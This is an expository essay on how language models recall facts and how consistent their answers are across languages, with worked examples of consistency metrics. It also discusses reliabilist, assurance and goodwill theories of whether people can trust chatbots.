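# Trust in AI, Factual Recall and Consistency Across Languages

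## What recall, trust and consistency across languages mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Many people now ask these programs questions they once took to an encyclopedia or a search engine. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, cite a survey of 48 national markets that found 10% of adults use an AI chatbot for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier.

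The programs answer in the language of the question, and the content of the answer can change with the language. In *Found in Translation*, Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3 8B, a small Meta model, "What are Mendel's Laws of Inheritance?" in English and in Hindi. The English answer was 365 words long and described three laws (segregation, independent assortment and dominance). The Hindi answer was 85 words long in translation. It stated that there were two types of law, then described a "second" and a "third" but no first.

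Llama-3 8B is weak by the standards of late 2026, but stronger models still differ between languages, though less. This raises the questions of whether trust in such a source depends, or should depend, on how well it recalls facts, and what it would show if a model gave the same answer in every language. It might show that the answer is right, that the model stores the fact in a form all its languages share, or only that the model makes the same mistakes in all of them.

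### Answering from memory

A language model learns facts by learning to predict text. Its developers collect web pages, books and other writing, and the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in that text. A training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. Sentences that name Rome as the capital of Italy appear many thousands of times, and each one adjusts the parameters in the same way. A fact that appears on only two obscure pages has very little effect. When training ends, the developers keep the parameters but not the text, and the parameters contain no entry for Italy that an engineer could look up, as in a database.

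To answer a question, the program turns it into a string of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of Italy is", it might give Rome 0.97 and Milan 0.01, with the rest spread over all other tokens. It draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the string and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define a prompted language model as one that assigns to each prompt x a probability distribution π(· | x) over all possible responses, where π(y | x) is the probability of producing exactly the response y.

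Because the last step is a random draw, the same model can give different answers to the same question in the same language. A setting called the temperature controls how often this happens. At zero, the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks less probable tokens more often. A model's self-consistency is how often it repeats its answer over many tries in one language.

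A question in Swahili is a different string of tokens from the same question in English, so the model starts its calculation from different input. Developers normally train one set of parameters on all the languages together, so a model may well be able to state in English a fact it learned from Arabic pages, but nothing in training guarantees this. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, found that several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. Here Arabic is the source language, the one in which the fact mostly appears in the training text, and the others are target languages.

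Factual recall means that a model produces a fact from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. The definition covers only what the model produces, because its parameters can hold facts that it doesn't give in answer to a plain question. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) tested recall of general facts in 13 languages. The model answered direct questions correctly 54.6% of the time. The researchers then had it consider where in the world a fact came from and pick a language to reason in before answering. With a majority vote over thirteen such attempts per question, accuracy reached 75.0%, although the model had received no new information.

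A wrong answer in a target language can therefore have more than one cause. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) use Nigeria's total fertility rate in 2023 as an example. A model might give the right figure in English and a wrong one in Yorùbá, which they call a language effect. Or it might be wrong in every language because its parameters don't contain the figure, which they call a knowledge effect. To separate the two, they wrote 100 questions on national statistics and asked each one about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English and four Nigerian languages. In English, eight models averaged about 50% on the British and American figures and 20% on the Nigerian ones, a gap that a language effect can't explain because the questions were all in English. They conclude that the missing facts are absent from the models. That is a little stronger than the test allows,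 given how much Diskind and colleagues recovered by asking differently, but the distinction between the two effects is sound.

A system can also answer by lookup. When a user asks a question, the system queries a search engine or database and adds the retrieved documents to the prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The model's parameters stopped changing when training ended, so it can report last week's news only if lookup or the user supplies it. Lookup also lets readers open the source and check whether it supports the answer, which they can't do when the model answers from recall.

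A model can still answer from memory when it is given a document. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote prompts that gave a famous person the wrong country, such as India for an American, and then asked where the person was from. A model would answer India if it followed the prompt and the United States if it relied on its training. Models with stronger recall often did worse at following the text. This is one reason recall still matters for products that search the web, and why experimenters measuring recall alone have to keep outside documents away from the model.

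### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will be right or will work, with no further attitude towards it. A commuter who leaves home at 8:10 to catch the 8:15 bus is relying on the bus. If it doesn't come, she will be annoyed and may start travelling another way, but the bus has not wronged her.

Trust involves more than reliance, but theories of trust disagree about what else it requires, and whether a good enough record can substitute for it. Everyday cases suggest that trust requires an expectation of honesty or goodwill. A man who leaves his daughter with a neighbour for the evening expects the neighbour to look after her because she cares about the child. If he comes home early and finds that the neighbour has gone out to dinner, he will feel betrayed, even though the girl slept the whole time and came to no harm.

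A source's trustworthiness consists of the properties that make trust in it well placed, whether or not anyone trusts it. A pharmacist who checks every dose twice is trustworthy even before she has had any customers.

For a source of facts, the obvious candidate for such a property is reliability, the probability that the source's answer to a given kind of question is true. Reliability can vary widely with the kind of question. When Afolabi and colleagues extended their test to all 54 African countries, in English, their best model got 98% of questions on politics right, 96% on culture and 26% on official statistics, so no single number describes how reliable it is. Its accuracy on politics would be a poor reason to trust it on fertility rates.

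A source is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are true. A modestly reliable source can still be useful if it is well calibrated, because its users can tell which answers to check.

How much people trust a source is also different from how much they should trust it. Surveys and experiments can measure people's actual trust, but how much they should trust a source depends on what makes trust well placed and whether the source has it. People sometimes trust too much, as when buyers believe a charming car dealer who is lying to them, and sometimes too little, as when patients ignore a brusque nurse who is right about the dose. An experiment can therefore settle whether better recall leads people to trust a model more, but not whether it should, although facts about models are relevant to that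 second question.

### Measuring agreement between languages

Cross-lingual consistency is the extent to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not those answers are correct. Translations count as equivalent, so "Munich" in English and "München" in German are the same answer. Researchers measure consistency in several ways, which can produce quite different scores for the same set of answers.

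Suppose a model answers ten questions in English and in Swahili, and each question has exactly one right answer. It is right in both languages on five of them, in English only on two and in Swahili only on one. On one question it gives the same wrong answer in both languages, and on the last it gives two different wrong answers. Its accuracy is 7/10 in English and 6/10 in Swahili. Three common measures treat the outcomes like this:

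| Outcome | Questions | Plain agreement | Overlap of right answers | Survival from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 5 | success | success | success |
| Right in English only | 2 | failure | failure | failure |
| Right in Swahili only | 1 | failure | failure | left out |
| Same wrong answer | 1 | success | left out | left out |
| Different wrong answers | 1 | failure | left out | left out |
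| **Score** | **10** | **6/10** | **5/8** | **5/7** |

Plain agreement is the share of questions on which the two answers match. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it in *MUBENCH*, a set of tests in 61 languages, and call it multilingual consistency. The overlap of right answers is the number of questions the model gets right in both languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. This ratio goes back at least to a 2020 study of multilingual models, and *SWORD* (2026), which tests models on distorted statements of fact, also uses it. The survival rate counts only the questions that the model answers correctly in English, and is the share of those it still answers correctly in Swahili. Ahmad and colleagues report it as directional consistency. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on which language is the starting point, and counting from Swahili to English gives 5/6 for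 the same ten questions.

Plain agreement gives a model credit for making the same error in every language. If the two different wrong answers in the example were the same, agreement would rise from 6/10 to 7/10, but the other two scores would not change and no user would be better off. A model that got all ten questions wrong but gave matching answers in both languages would score 10/10. Ahmad and colleagues chose their directional measure for this reason.

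Their choice solves only part of the problem. Suppose the model loses the two facts it could produce only in English, so that it now gets them wrong in both languages. Survival from English rises from 5/7 to 5/5, and the overlap of right answers from 5/8 to 5/6, even though the model has got worse. This happens because questions that the model gets wrong in both languages drop out of the count, so neither figure means much without the accuracy in each language.

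Han and colleagues also report agreement divided by the average accuracy of the two languages, to make language pairs comparable. This does not help either, because shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy. In the example, the score is 0.6 divided by 0.65, or 0.92. A model that answered one question in ten correctly and gave the same answers in both languages would score 10.

Aggarwal and colleagues compare error rates instead of answers. With μ<sub>a</sub> as the error rate on questions about a country in that country's own language, and μ<sub>n</sub> as the error rate on such questions in other languages, their knowledge transferability score is

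$$\text{KTS} = 2\left(\frac{1}{|\mu_a - \mu_n| + 1} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

A model that is wrong 90% of the time in both conditions gets the maximum score of 1, even if it makes different errors in each. The researchers acknowledge this and combine the score with one for recall, so that a model cannot get a good combined score through equal error rates alone.

The first systematic study of the subject used a more elaborate measure. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, gave models a list of candidate answers for each question and compared how the model ranked the whole list in two languages. Their measure, RankC, is

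$$\text{RankC}(l,l') = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{e^{-1} + e^{-2} + \dots + e^{-N_i}}.$$

Here |Q| is the number of questions, N<sub>i</sub> is the number of candidates for question i, and P@j is the share of the top j candidates in one language that are also among the top j in the other. The weights w<sub>j</sub> fall steeply as j increases, so agreement at the top of the lists counts most.

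Qi and colleagues give an example with three candidates for the original language of the film *The Godfather*. In English the model ranks Italian first, then English, then Russian. In Spanish it ranks Italian first, then Russian, then English. P@1 is 1 because the top choices match, P@2 is 1/2 because the top two share only one candidate, and P@3 is 1 because both lists contain all three. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the total consistency score is 0.88, even though the right answer is English and the model is wrong in both languages. Qi and colleagues deliberately measured consistency separately from accuracy, and they count a shared error as a sign that two languages draw on common representations.

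RankC can also be hard to interpret because it scores the whole ranking of candidate answers, while someone who asks for the capital of China sees only the top one. With ten candidates, the top place carries about 63% of the weight. A model that gives the same answer to every question in two languages may therefore score as little as 0.79, if it ranks the other nine candidates in opposite orders. If its answers differ on every question, it may still score as much as 0.37, provided the two rankings differ only in the order of the first two candidates. Han and colleagues dropped RankC on these grounds.

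The measure is still in use, partly because the ideal one is out of reach. Liu and colleagues define consistency by a round trip. Take an English prompt x, translate it into Swahili, sample a response there and translate the response back. If π<sub>E</sub> is the distribution of the model's direct English responses and r<sub>E</sub> the distribution that the round trip produces, the model is consistent on x to within ε when

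$$D\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,r_E^{\,T}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

for some exponent T, and when the same holds starting from Swahili. D is a divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions are identical, and the exponent makes up for the extra blur that two translations add. Computing D would mean summing over every possible response, so Liu and colleagues fall back on RankC where a test supplies candidates. For open-ended answers they use the overlap of right ones.

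Consistency across languages is better measured by comparing whole distributions of answers, because comparing single answers can mislead. If a model answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time in both English and Swahili, the two distributions are identical, yet one answer drawn from each will match only 52% of the time (36% for two As and 16% for two Bs). The mismatches come from the model's inconsistency within each language, not from a difference between the languages. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) deals with this by drawing ten answers at each of two temperatures, converting them all to English and measuring the distance between the resulting distributions.

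Long answers need another method because two paragraphs rarely match word for word. Gupta and colleagues translate the foreign answer into English, break both answers into separate claims and count how many claims in each answer are supported by the other. Checking in both directions matters because a short, vague answer may be consistent with the English one and still omit most of its content, as the Hindi account of Mendel did. Translation also adds noise. When the team translated English answers into ten languages and back, the results scored from 0.86 to 0.94 against the originals, so 0.9 may be close to the best score any model could get.

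### Why accuracy brings consistency and not the reverse

When each question has one right answer, a model that is perfectly accurate in every language is also perfectly consistent, as Diskind and colleagues note. An imperfect model with accuracy a in English and b in Swahili must be right in both languages on at least a + b − 1 of the questions, and its answers agree on those. If it is 95% accurate in each language, its answers must agree on at least 90% of the questions. At 70% and 60%, as in the example above, the minimum is 30%. High agreement in a strong model is therefore partly a result of its accuracy, and measuring it adds little information when the accuracy is already known.

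Consistent answers are not necessarily correct. A program that answered "Paris" to every question in every language would be perfectly consistent and nearly always wrong. When answers in two languages agree, they are either both correct or both wrong in the same way.

Diskind and colleagues try to separate the consistency that comes with accuracy from consistency that doesn't. They sort pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right, and record how often the answers in each group match under ordinary questioning. From these rates they predict how much agreement a new method should produce given its accuracy. Reasoning in several languages and taking a vote produced 6 percentage points more agreement than predicted, which they count as a gain in consistency for its own sake. But two right answers to a one-answer question always match, and a right answer never matches a wrong one.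 Apart from errors by the judge (another language model, in this study), the surplus must therefore consist of additional shared errors. These may make a system more predictable, which is the benefit Diskind and colleagues have in mind, but they don't give users any more correct answers.

All of this assumes that each question has one right answer, but some have several. In Manev's example, a model may name one of a public figure's two nationalities in English and the other in German, and be correct both times. Medicine is a harder case. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) describes a dispute between researchers who think a medical question has the same correct answer in every language and others who would adapt the answer to the asker's location and culture. Researchers in the first group often build their assumption into their tests. Some use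 Spanish physicians' answers as the standard for other languages without consulting physicians from any other country. Liu and colleagues, who train models to agree across languages, warn that pushing agreement too far could erase legitimate differences. Someone who asks in Japanese which number to call for an ambulance probably needs 119, while someone who asks in German probably needs 112. Giving both the same number would raise a model's agreement score, but one of them would get the wrong number.

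## The view that trust should follow a record of accuracy

People consult a source of facts because they want true beliefs, so it seems natural to believe a source to the degree that its answers tend to be true. A forecaster whose rain warnings come true nine times in ten deserves more belief than one whose warnings come true half the time, even if the second is more likeable. On this view, trust is just reliance plus the judgement that the source is reliable. A language model that answers from memory would therefore deserve belief roughly to the degree that it recalls facts correctly.

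A short calculation supports matching belief to reliability. Suppose a source's answers to some kind of question are true with probability r, and a user who knows nothing else about the matter believes each answer with confidence c. A standard penalty for misplaced confidence is the squared distance between c and the truth, which counts as 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. The expected penalty is

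$$r(1-c)^2 + (1-r)c^2 = r(1-r) + (c-r)^2.$$

The first term on the right depends only on the source. The second is what the user adds, and it is zero only when c equals r. Someone who puts 90% confidence in answers that are right 26% of the time adds 0.41 to the penalty. Someone who puts 50% confidence in answers that are right 98% of the time adds 0.23, so trusting too little also raises the penalty.

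The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument for this view in 1748. He argued that nothing in a report guarantees its truth. We believe witnesses because we have found that people's reports usually match the facts, and the strength of our belief should depend on how regularly they have matched. A hundred favourable cases against fifty unfavourable ones leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one make us fairly sure.

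Hume also weighed each report against how unlikely the reported event was, most famously in his argument against believing in miracles. Suppose a source answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no, and it says yes to a claim that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true. Out of 100,000 such claims, 100 would be true, and the source would say yes to 95 of them. It would also say yes to 4,995 of the 99,900 false ones, so only about 2% of its yes answers would be right. A user who gets a startling answer from a chatbot with a good record therefore still has reason to doubt it.

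In the 1970s the American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed process reliabilism, a general theory on which a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Fricker, in *Unreliable Testimony*, calls reliabilism the dominant theory in contemporary analytic epistemology. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, quote Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, but a good cup that a bad machine made by luck does not.

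Hume requires the believer to have experience of the source's accuracy, while Goldman's original version of reliabilism requires only that the process producing the belief be reliable, whether or not the believer knows it is. On Goldman's theory, someone who has never seen a test of her chatbot could still get justified beliefs from it if it is reliable.

### Belief by default or belief for a reason

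Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence before believing a speaker. Reductionists, of whom Hume is the usual example, think she does, and that the evidence must come from her own perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists think she may believe what she hears unless she has a reason not to. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses two versions of anti-reductionism. Tyler Burge holds that people are entitled to accept anything that someone presents to them as true and that they understand, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Richard Foley holds that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no particular information that those people are reliable.

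The main argument for belief by default is that nobody has checked enough of what they are told to base their trust on a record of accuracy. Children believe thousands of things on their parents' word, and an adult who tried to verify them all would soon be relying on other people's reports. Goldman thinks reductionists may have an answer. When an adult mentions the furry cat, a small child can usually see the cat and see that the adult sees it too. From many such cases, the child could learn that people generally talk about things they are in a position to know. Goldman does not press this argument very hard, and it is more convincing for things a child can see than for subjects like chemistry.

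For a reductionist, a lifetime of dealing with people is weak evidence about a chatbot. Hume thought people were mostly truthful because experience showed that they had fairly good memories, some inclination to tell the truth and a sense of shame when caught lying. Experience with people doesn't show that a language model has these traits. On this view, the user needs evidence about the program itself, such as answers she has checked or test results. Without it, she should suspend judgement even if the answer happens to be right.

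An anti-reductionist can let a user believe the first answer she gets, provided that the default trust in testimony covers machines, which is doubtful. Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and present AI systems probably have no intentions. Burge's wording might still cover a chatbot, whose answers at least look like statements presented as true. Foley's reasoning fits less well because, according to Goldman, it rests partly on other people's similarity to oneself, and a language model resembles its user much less than a neighbour does. Bell proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier where the comparison helps, without holding that it is one.

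The dispute matters less once the user knows something about the source. Goldman imagines a driver sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A user is in much the same position as the driver who has seen the blindfold if she asks a chatbot about Nigeria's fertility rate knowing how badly even the best model in Afolabi and colleagues' test did on African official statistics. Trusting by default also doesn't help when two chatbots contradict each other, since she cannot believe both. Whichever theory she started from, she needs evidence about which chatbot is more reliable.

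### Track records and good informants

In a 2001 paper, Goldman considers how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot judge the issue herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts (which count for less if those experts merely copy one another), credentials and appraisals by people who know the field, signs of bias, and the experts' track records.

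An advantage of a track record is that a novice can use it without understanding the experts' reasoning. Goldman separates esoteric statements, which the novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which she may be able to check now or later. Most people cannot follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but anyone can look at the sky on the day. Several correct predictions give people a reason to believe the astronomer about other things, including things they will never be able to check. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good.

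Some of the other evidence is less useful for judging chatbots. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth replies in a debate may suggest that a speaker knows the subject well, but warns that practised debaters can sound better informed than they are. A language model writes smoothly about nearly everything, including facts it gets wrong, so its fluency is even weaker evidence of knowledge.

The British philosopher Edward Craig arrived at a similar view by asking why people have a concept of knowledge. In a 1990 book he suggested that the concept grew out of a need to pick out good informants. In a small group without books or instruments, for example, someone who wants to know whether a predator is nearby may be able to find out from a person up a tree. A good informant is within reach, likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes, and recognisable as likely to be right. To recognise such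 a person, the inquirer needs what Craig calls an indicator property, a detectable feature, such as being up the tree or having a good record, that goes with telling the truth on the matter in question.

Craig's account shows why reliability alone is little help to someone deciding what to believe. If a chatbot gives a correct population figure and an invented one in the same tone, the reader can't tell which to use. A published record of the chatbot's accuracy on that kind of question would help, as would well-calibrated statements of confidence.

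### Applying the view to machines

Craig distinguished informants from mere sources of information. A visitor with a dripping umbrella is a source of information about the weather even if she never mentions it. Philosophers have since argued over which group machines belong to. Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, argues that at least some robots can give testimony, while a calculator or a sundial cannot. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, denies that beliefs people get from conversational AI are based on testimony. Wheeler notes that the classification can have social and legal consequences. It makes little difference to a reliabilist, who would reject both a sundial in the shade and a witness who was looking the other way as unreliable.

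Durán and Formanek developed a version of reliabilism for computers, called computational reliabilism. They hold that a belief about a computer simulation's results is justified when a reliable simulation produced it. A simulation runs through far too many steps for any person to check, so if believing a result required checking every step, nobody could reasonably believe any result. A language model also runs through too many steps to check, since it uses billions of parameters to produce each word.

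Unlike Goldman's original theory, Durán and Formanek's also requires researchers to give reasons for thinking that their ways of establishing reliability are themselves reliable. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of such evidence. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether differently built models give the same result. They can look at how well the techniques have worked before, and they can draw on experts' knowledge of the subject. To illustrate the second source, Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that used a coarser grid of populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when infections would peak but differed by 5–10% on how much of the population would fall ill. A past record is thus only part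 of the evidence, although validation also involves comparing outputs with the facts.

In a later chapter, Durán extends the theory from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. In *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) warns against reading too much into a high score. A neural network that its developers presented as able to identify criminals from photographs of faces was about 95% accurate, but the score came almost entirely from matching facial traits between the training and test photographs. The program contained no model of what criminality is or what causes it, and no scientific debate had followed the findings. Someone who holds the accuracy view can accept this criticism, because it concerns whether success on one set of photographs predicts success elsewhere, and users need accuracy on the cases they will bring.

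Löschke (2025) makes a different proposal in *Credible LLMs*, a talk on research still in progress. The announcement of the talk replaces trustworthiness with credibility as the standard for language models, though Löschke keeps both in the talk itself. In his account, a trustworthy adviser cares about the good of the person asking, while a credible adviser knows the subject and aims at the truth. During the pandemic, for example, a virologist could credibly say how far infections would rise without a lockdown, but someone else had to weigh that against the harm to schoolchildren. Language models have no aims, so Löschke translates aiming at the truth into requirements on their behaviour. They should not nudge users towards a decision, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to have expertise they lack. He adds that users should treat a model's answer as one piece of evidence among others,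 not as a replacement for their own judgement.

Löschke argues that reliability is not enough for trust. His example is a climber who must get down a mountain before dark or freeze, and whose only rope looks old. The climber relies on the rope without being confident that it will hold. This shows that reliance can be reasonable when there is little evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show that a reliable source lacks anything. Löschke also says that advice, unlike a rope, gives people reasons. But a thermometer reading of 40°C also gives a parent a reason to call a doctor, because thermometers are accurate.

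Much of what Löschke requires also follows from accuracy and calibration. A model that tells people what they want to hear will be wrong whenever they hope for something false, and marking the limits of its expertise is part of being well calibrated. The ban on nudging doesn't follow from either, since a model could push someone towards a decision using only true statements. It belongs with honesty, which other theories of trust treat as a separate requirement.

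### Average scores and single questions

A user who judges a single answer by a model's record is relying on a score from many questions, and that score depends on which questions were included. Afolabi and colleagues' best model scored 98% on politics and 26% on official statistics. It would score 62% on a test divided equally between the two, and 91% on a test with nine political questions for every statistical one.

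It is hard to choose a record for the right kind of question, because every question belongs to many kinds. Nigeria's fertility rate in 2023 is an official statistic, a fact about Africa, a fact about a large country and a number, and the model may have a different accuracy on each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class to this one question does not solve it. Models choose words partly at random, so a model answers even a single question correctly at a definite rate, but someone would have to know the answer already to measure that rate.

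Roth and Tolbert distinguish finding the probability for one individual case from making many such predictions at once, and argue that scale makes the second problem easier. A developer with a million graded answers can compare a model's confidence with its accuracy on many overlapping groups of questions, such as those on statistics, Africa or numbers, and correct the model wherever the two differ. This doesn't settle which group is the right one for a particular question, but it makes the choice matter less. A user without such data can do something similar on a small scale by using the narrowest group that has a reasonable number of results, though her estimate will be tentative because narrow groups contain few results.

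Averages also count all errors equally. The philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that a very rare mistake can be so bad that we stop regarding a system as reliable, even though it barely changes the error rate. Durán gives the example of a program that almost always identifies suspects correctly but places one innocent person at a crime scene. In reply, Durán proposes tracing each serious error to evidence of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. One American system wrongly flagged a patient as a drug user because her pets' prescriptions appeared under her name, and nobody assessing the system had considered that possibility. If a serious error might be a random glitch, Durán suggests running the program again under similar conditions, because a repeated error is strong evidence of a systematic fault.

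A simpler reply is to separate what to believe from what to do. If a model is right about drug doses 99.9% of the time, a nurse can reasonably be 99.9% confident in its answer, but she should still check before giving the injection if a wrong dose would do ten thousand times as much harm as a right one does good. Craig's account allows for this, since a good informant must be likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes, and some purposes require a much higher likelihood than others. Humphreys's cases are a good reason to report serious errors separately from the average, but they do not show that belief should follow anything other than accuracy.

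### Who can check the record

Someone has to know the right answers to check whether a source gives them, and a person who knows them has little need of the source. For example, a historian can assess a chatbot's answers about history, but the historian's students are the ones who want to use it.

Goldman's distinction between esoteric and exoteric statements provides part of the reply, because a user can check some answers and rely on the source for others. A small sample of checked answers can expose a bad source, but she needs a large one to establish that a source is excellent. If she checks 30 answers and all are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, since a source that bad would pass this test one time in twenty. To bring that figure down to 1%, she would have to check about 300 answers without finding a mistake.

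A record that an ordinary user compiles herself will also tend to overstate a model's accuracy. The facts she knows or can quickly confirm mostly appear on many web pages, and those are the facts the model is most likely to have learned. The model most often gets obscure facts wrong, which are the ones she most needs help with.

Most people will have to depend on specialists who test chatbots on questions with known answers and publish the scores, much as they depend on laboratories to test car seats. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* places a similar duty on the responsible parties for a computational system, who cannot simply assume that its results are correct, because errors may have serious moral and legal consequences. Relying on specialists allows a user's trust in a chatbot to follow its accuracy without her checking it herself, but she must then trust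 the specialists. She has to judge their competence and independence by their credentials and interests as well as by any record of their own.

### Whether lookup makes recall unimportant

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. If a system can find Nigeria's fertility rate on the statistics office's website, it seems to matter little whether the model remembers it. Let s be the chance that the search finds a document with the right answer, u the chance that the model then answers correctly, and g the chance that it answers correctly when the search fails. The system's accuracy is

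$$A = s\,u + (1-s)\,g.$$

Recall directly affects accuracy only through g. If s is 0.9, u is 0.95 and g is 0.5, accuracy is 90.5%. Raising g to 0.8, a very large improvement in recall, brings accuracy to 93.5%. Raising u to 0.99 instead brings it to 94.1%. When searches usually work, a small improvement in reading can therefore raise accuracy more than a large improvement in recall.

Recall matters more when searches often fail. With s at 0.4, the same improvement in recall raises accuracy from 68% to 86%. But searches tend to fail on facts that few people have written about, and models seldom recall those facts either.

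Good recall can also improve the search itself, because a model that already knows something about a subject can choose better search terms and notice when a page is implausible. When models with strong recall ignored the wrong countries in Aggarwal and colleagues' prompts, the researchers counted this as a weakness. It would be one if the text were a novel or a correction of an outdated fact, but it helps a user who wants to know where the person really comes from.

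A system that searches also faces Goldman's novice problem. When two websites give different figures, it has to choose between them, and the evidence Goldman lists for human novices is relevant, including the sites' interests and past accuracy. His definition of an expert allows for this kind of skill, since it requires a substantial stock of true beliefs and the ability to apply them to new questions, which may include consulting outside data banks. Goldman also recognises a weaker sense of "expert", for someone who knows the evidence and the main opinions in a field without necessarily being right about the answers. A model with good lookup and modest recall might qualify in that sense.

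A recall test therefore measures a different process from the one that produces a searching chatbot's answers, and a reliabilist would want the record of the whole system. When a model answers from memory, its recall on a class of questions is the same as its reliability on them, so on the accuracy view good recall is necessary and sufficient for believing it. Good recall is no longer necessary once the system can search, just as a librarian who remembers few facts can be an excellent informant. It is also not sufficient, because a model that remembers many facts can still copy a wrong figure from a bad page. Recall is then one sign of competence among several, and it is a better sign the more closely the tested questions resemble the user's.

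## The view that trust needs more than accurate recall

Many philosophers think that a good record justifies only reliance, so a model that answers from memory and is nearly always right could still fail to deserve trust. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a car salesman who says nothing false but lets a customer keep a badly mistaken idea of the car's condition. Someone who checked his statements one by one would find no errors, but a customer who had trusted him would still feel betrayed.

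### Goodwill, commitment and assurance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. She thought trust was reliance on another person's goodwill, and defined it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, merely relied on him. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because they were depending on his habits and not on his goodwill.

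Baier also noticed that the people we trust usually have some discretion. A good babysitter works out for himself what the parents would want, but one who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, even if he meant well. Someone who answers a question also has discretion, because he chooses what to mention and what to leave out. The car salesman abuses this discretion, and we can't detect this by counting his false statements.

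The British philosopher Katherine Hawley rejected the idea that motives distinguish trust from reliance. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains, she thought that we trust a person with a task when we believe she is committed to it and rely on her to meet that commitment. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and you eat the leftovers. You rely on her, but she does you no wrong if she brings less one day. If the two of you had planned to share lunch, you could reasonably expect an apology. Hawley's account also allows for trust without goodwill. A patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes him, provided that she has agreed to operate and keeps her commitments.

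The assurance theory applies a similar idea to testimony. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. A wet umbrella in the hall is evidence of rain. A friend who tells you it is raining gives you evidence too, but she also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, which Moran thinks gives you a different kind of reason to believe it. An article on ChatGPT in The Conversation illustrates the theory with a speaker who guesses that it is raining and happens to be right. The listener gets a true belief but has still been let down, because the speaker had nothing to back up the assurance.

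These theories add conditions for trust but keep accuracy as one of them. In *Trust*, her later lectures, Baier included belief in the other person's competence alongside belief in their goodwill. Moran also allows that a speaker's assurance can be a bad reason for belief in the wrong circumstances. For example, a friend who is always wrong about train times is a poor source for them, however kind and committed the friend is.

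It is less clear how much the requirements beyond accuracy matter when the listener only wants facts. Pritchard uses the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately and well because her job requires it. He thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they discovered her real beliefs, and concludes that she is not trustworthy. He also says they can and should rely on what she tells them. They have lost no true beliefs, so the accuracy view is right if the only question is what to believe in class. Her insincerity matters more when a pupil asks a question outside the syllabus, because her accuracy in class came from following the syllabus and is a poor guide to how she will answer.

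### Whether people can trust a machine

Philosophers disagree about what follows for language models if trust requires goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Some conclude that people can only rely on the models, not trust them, however accurate they become. Others conclude that people can trust a model that meets conditions beyond accuracy. They define these conditions by what a system does, so a machine could meet them without feelings or intentions.

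The article in The Conversation takes the first position. On the assurance theory, ChatGPT offers no assurance because it cannot take responsibility for its statements, so people may sometimes rely on it but should not trust it. Hawley's theory leads to a similar result unless somebody, such as a developer, has made a commitment on the program's behalf. The philosopher Karen Jones, who like Baier ties trust to goodwill, counts firms and government bodies among the things people can trust. But when the article appeared, OpenAI's website warned that ChatGPT "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times", which is closer to declining a commitment than making one.

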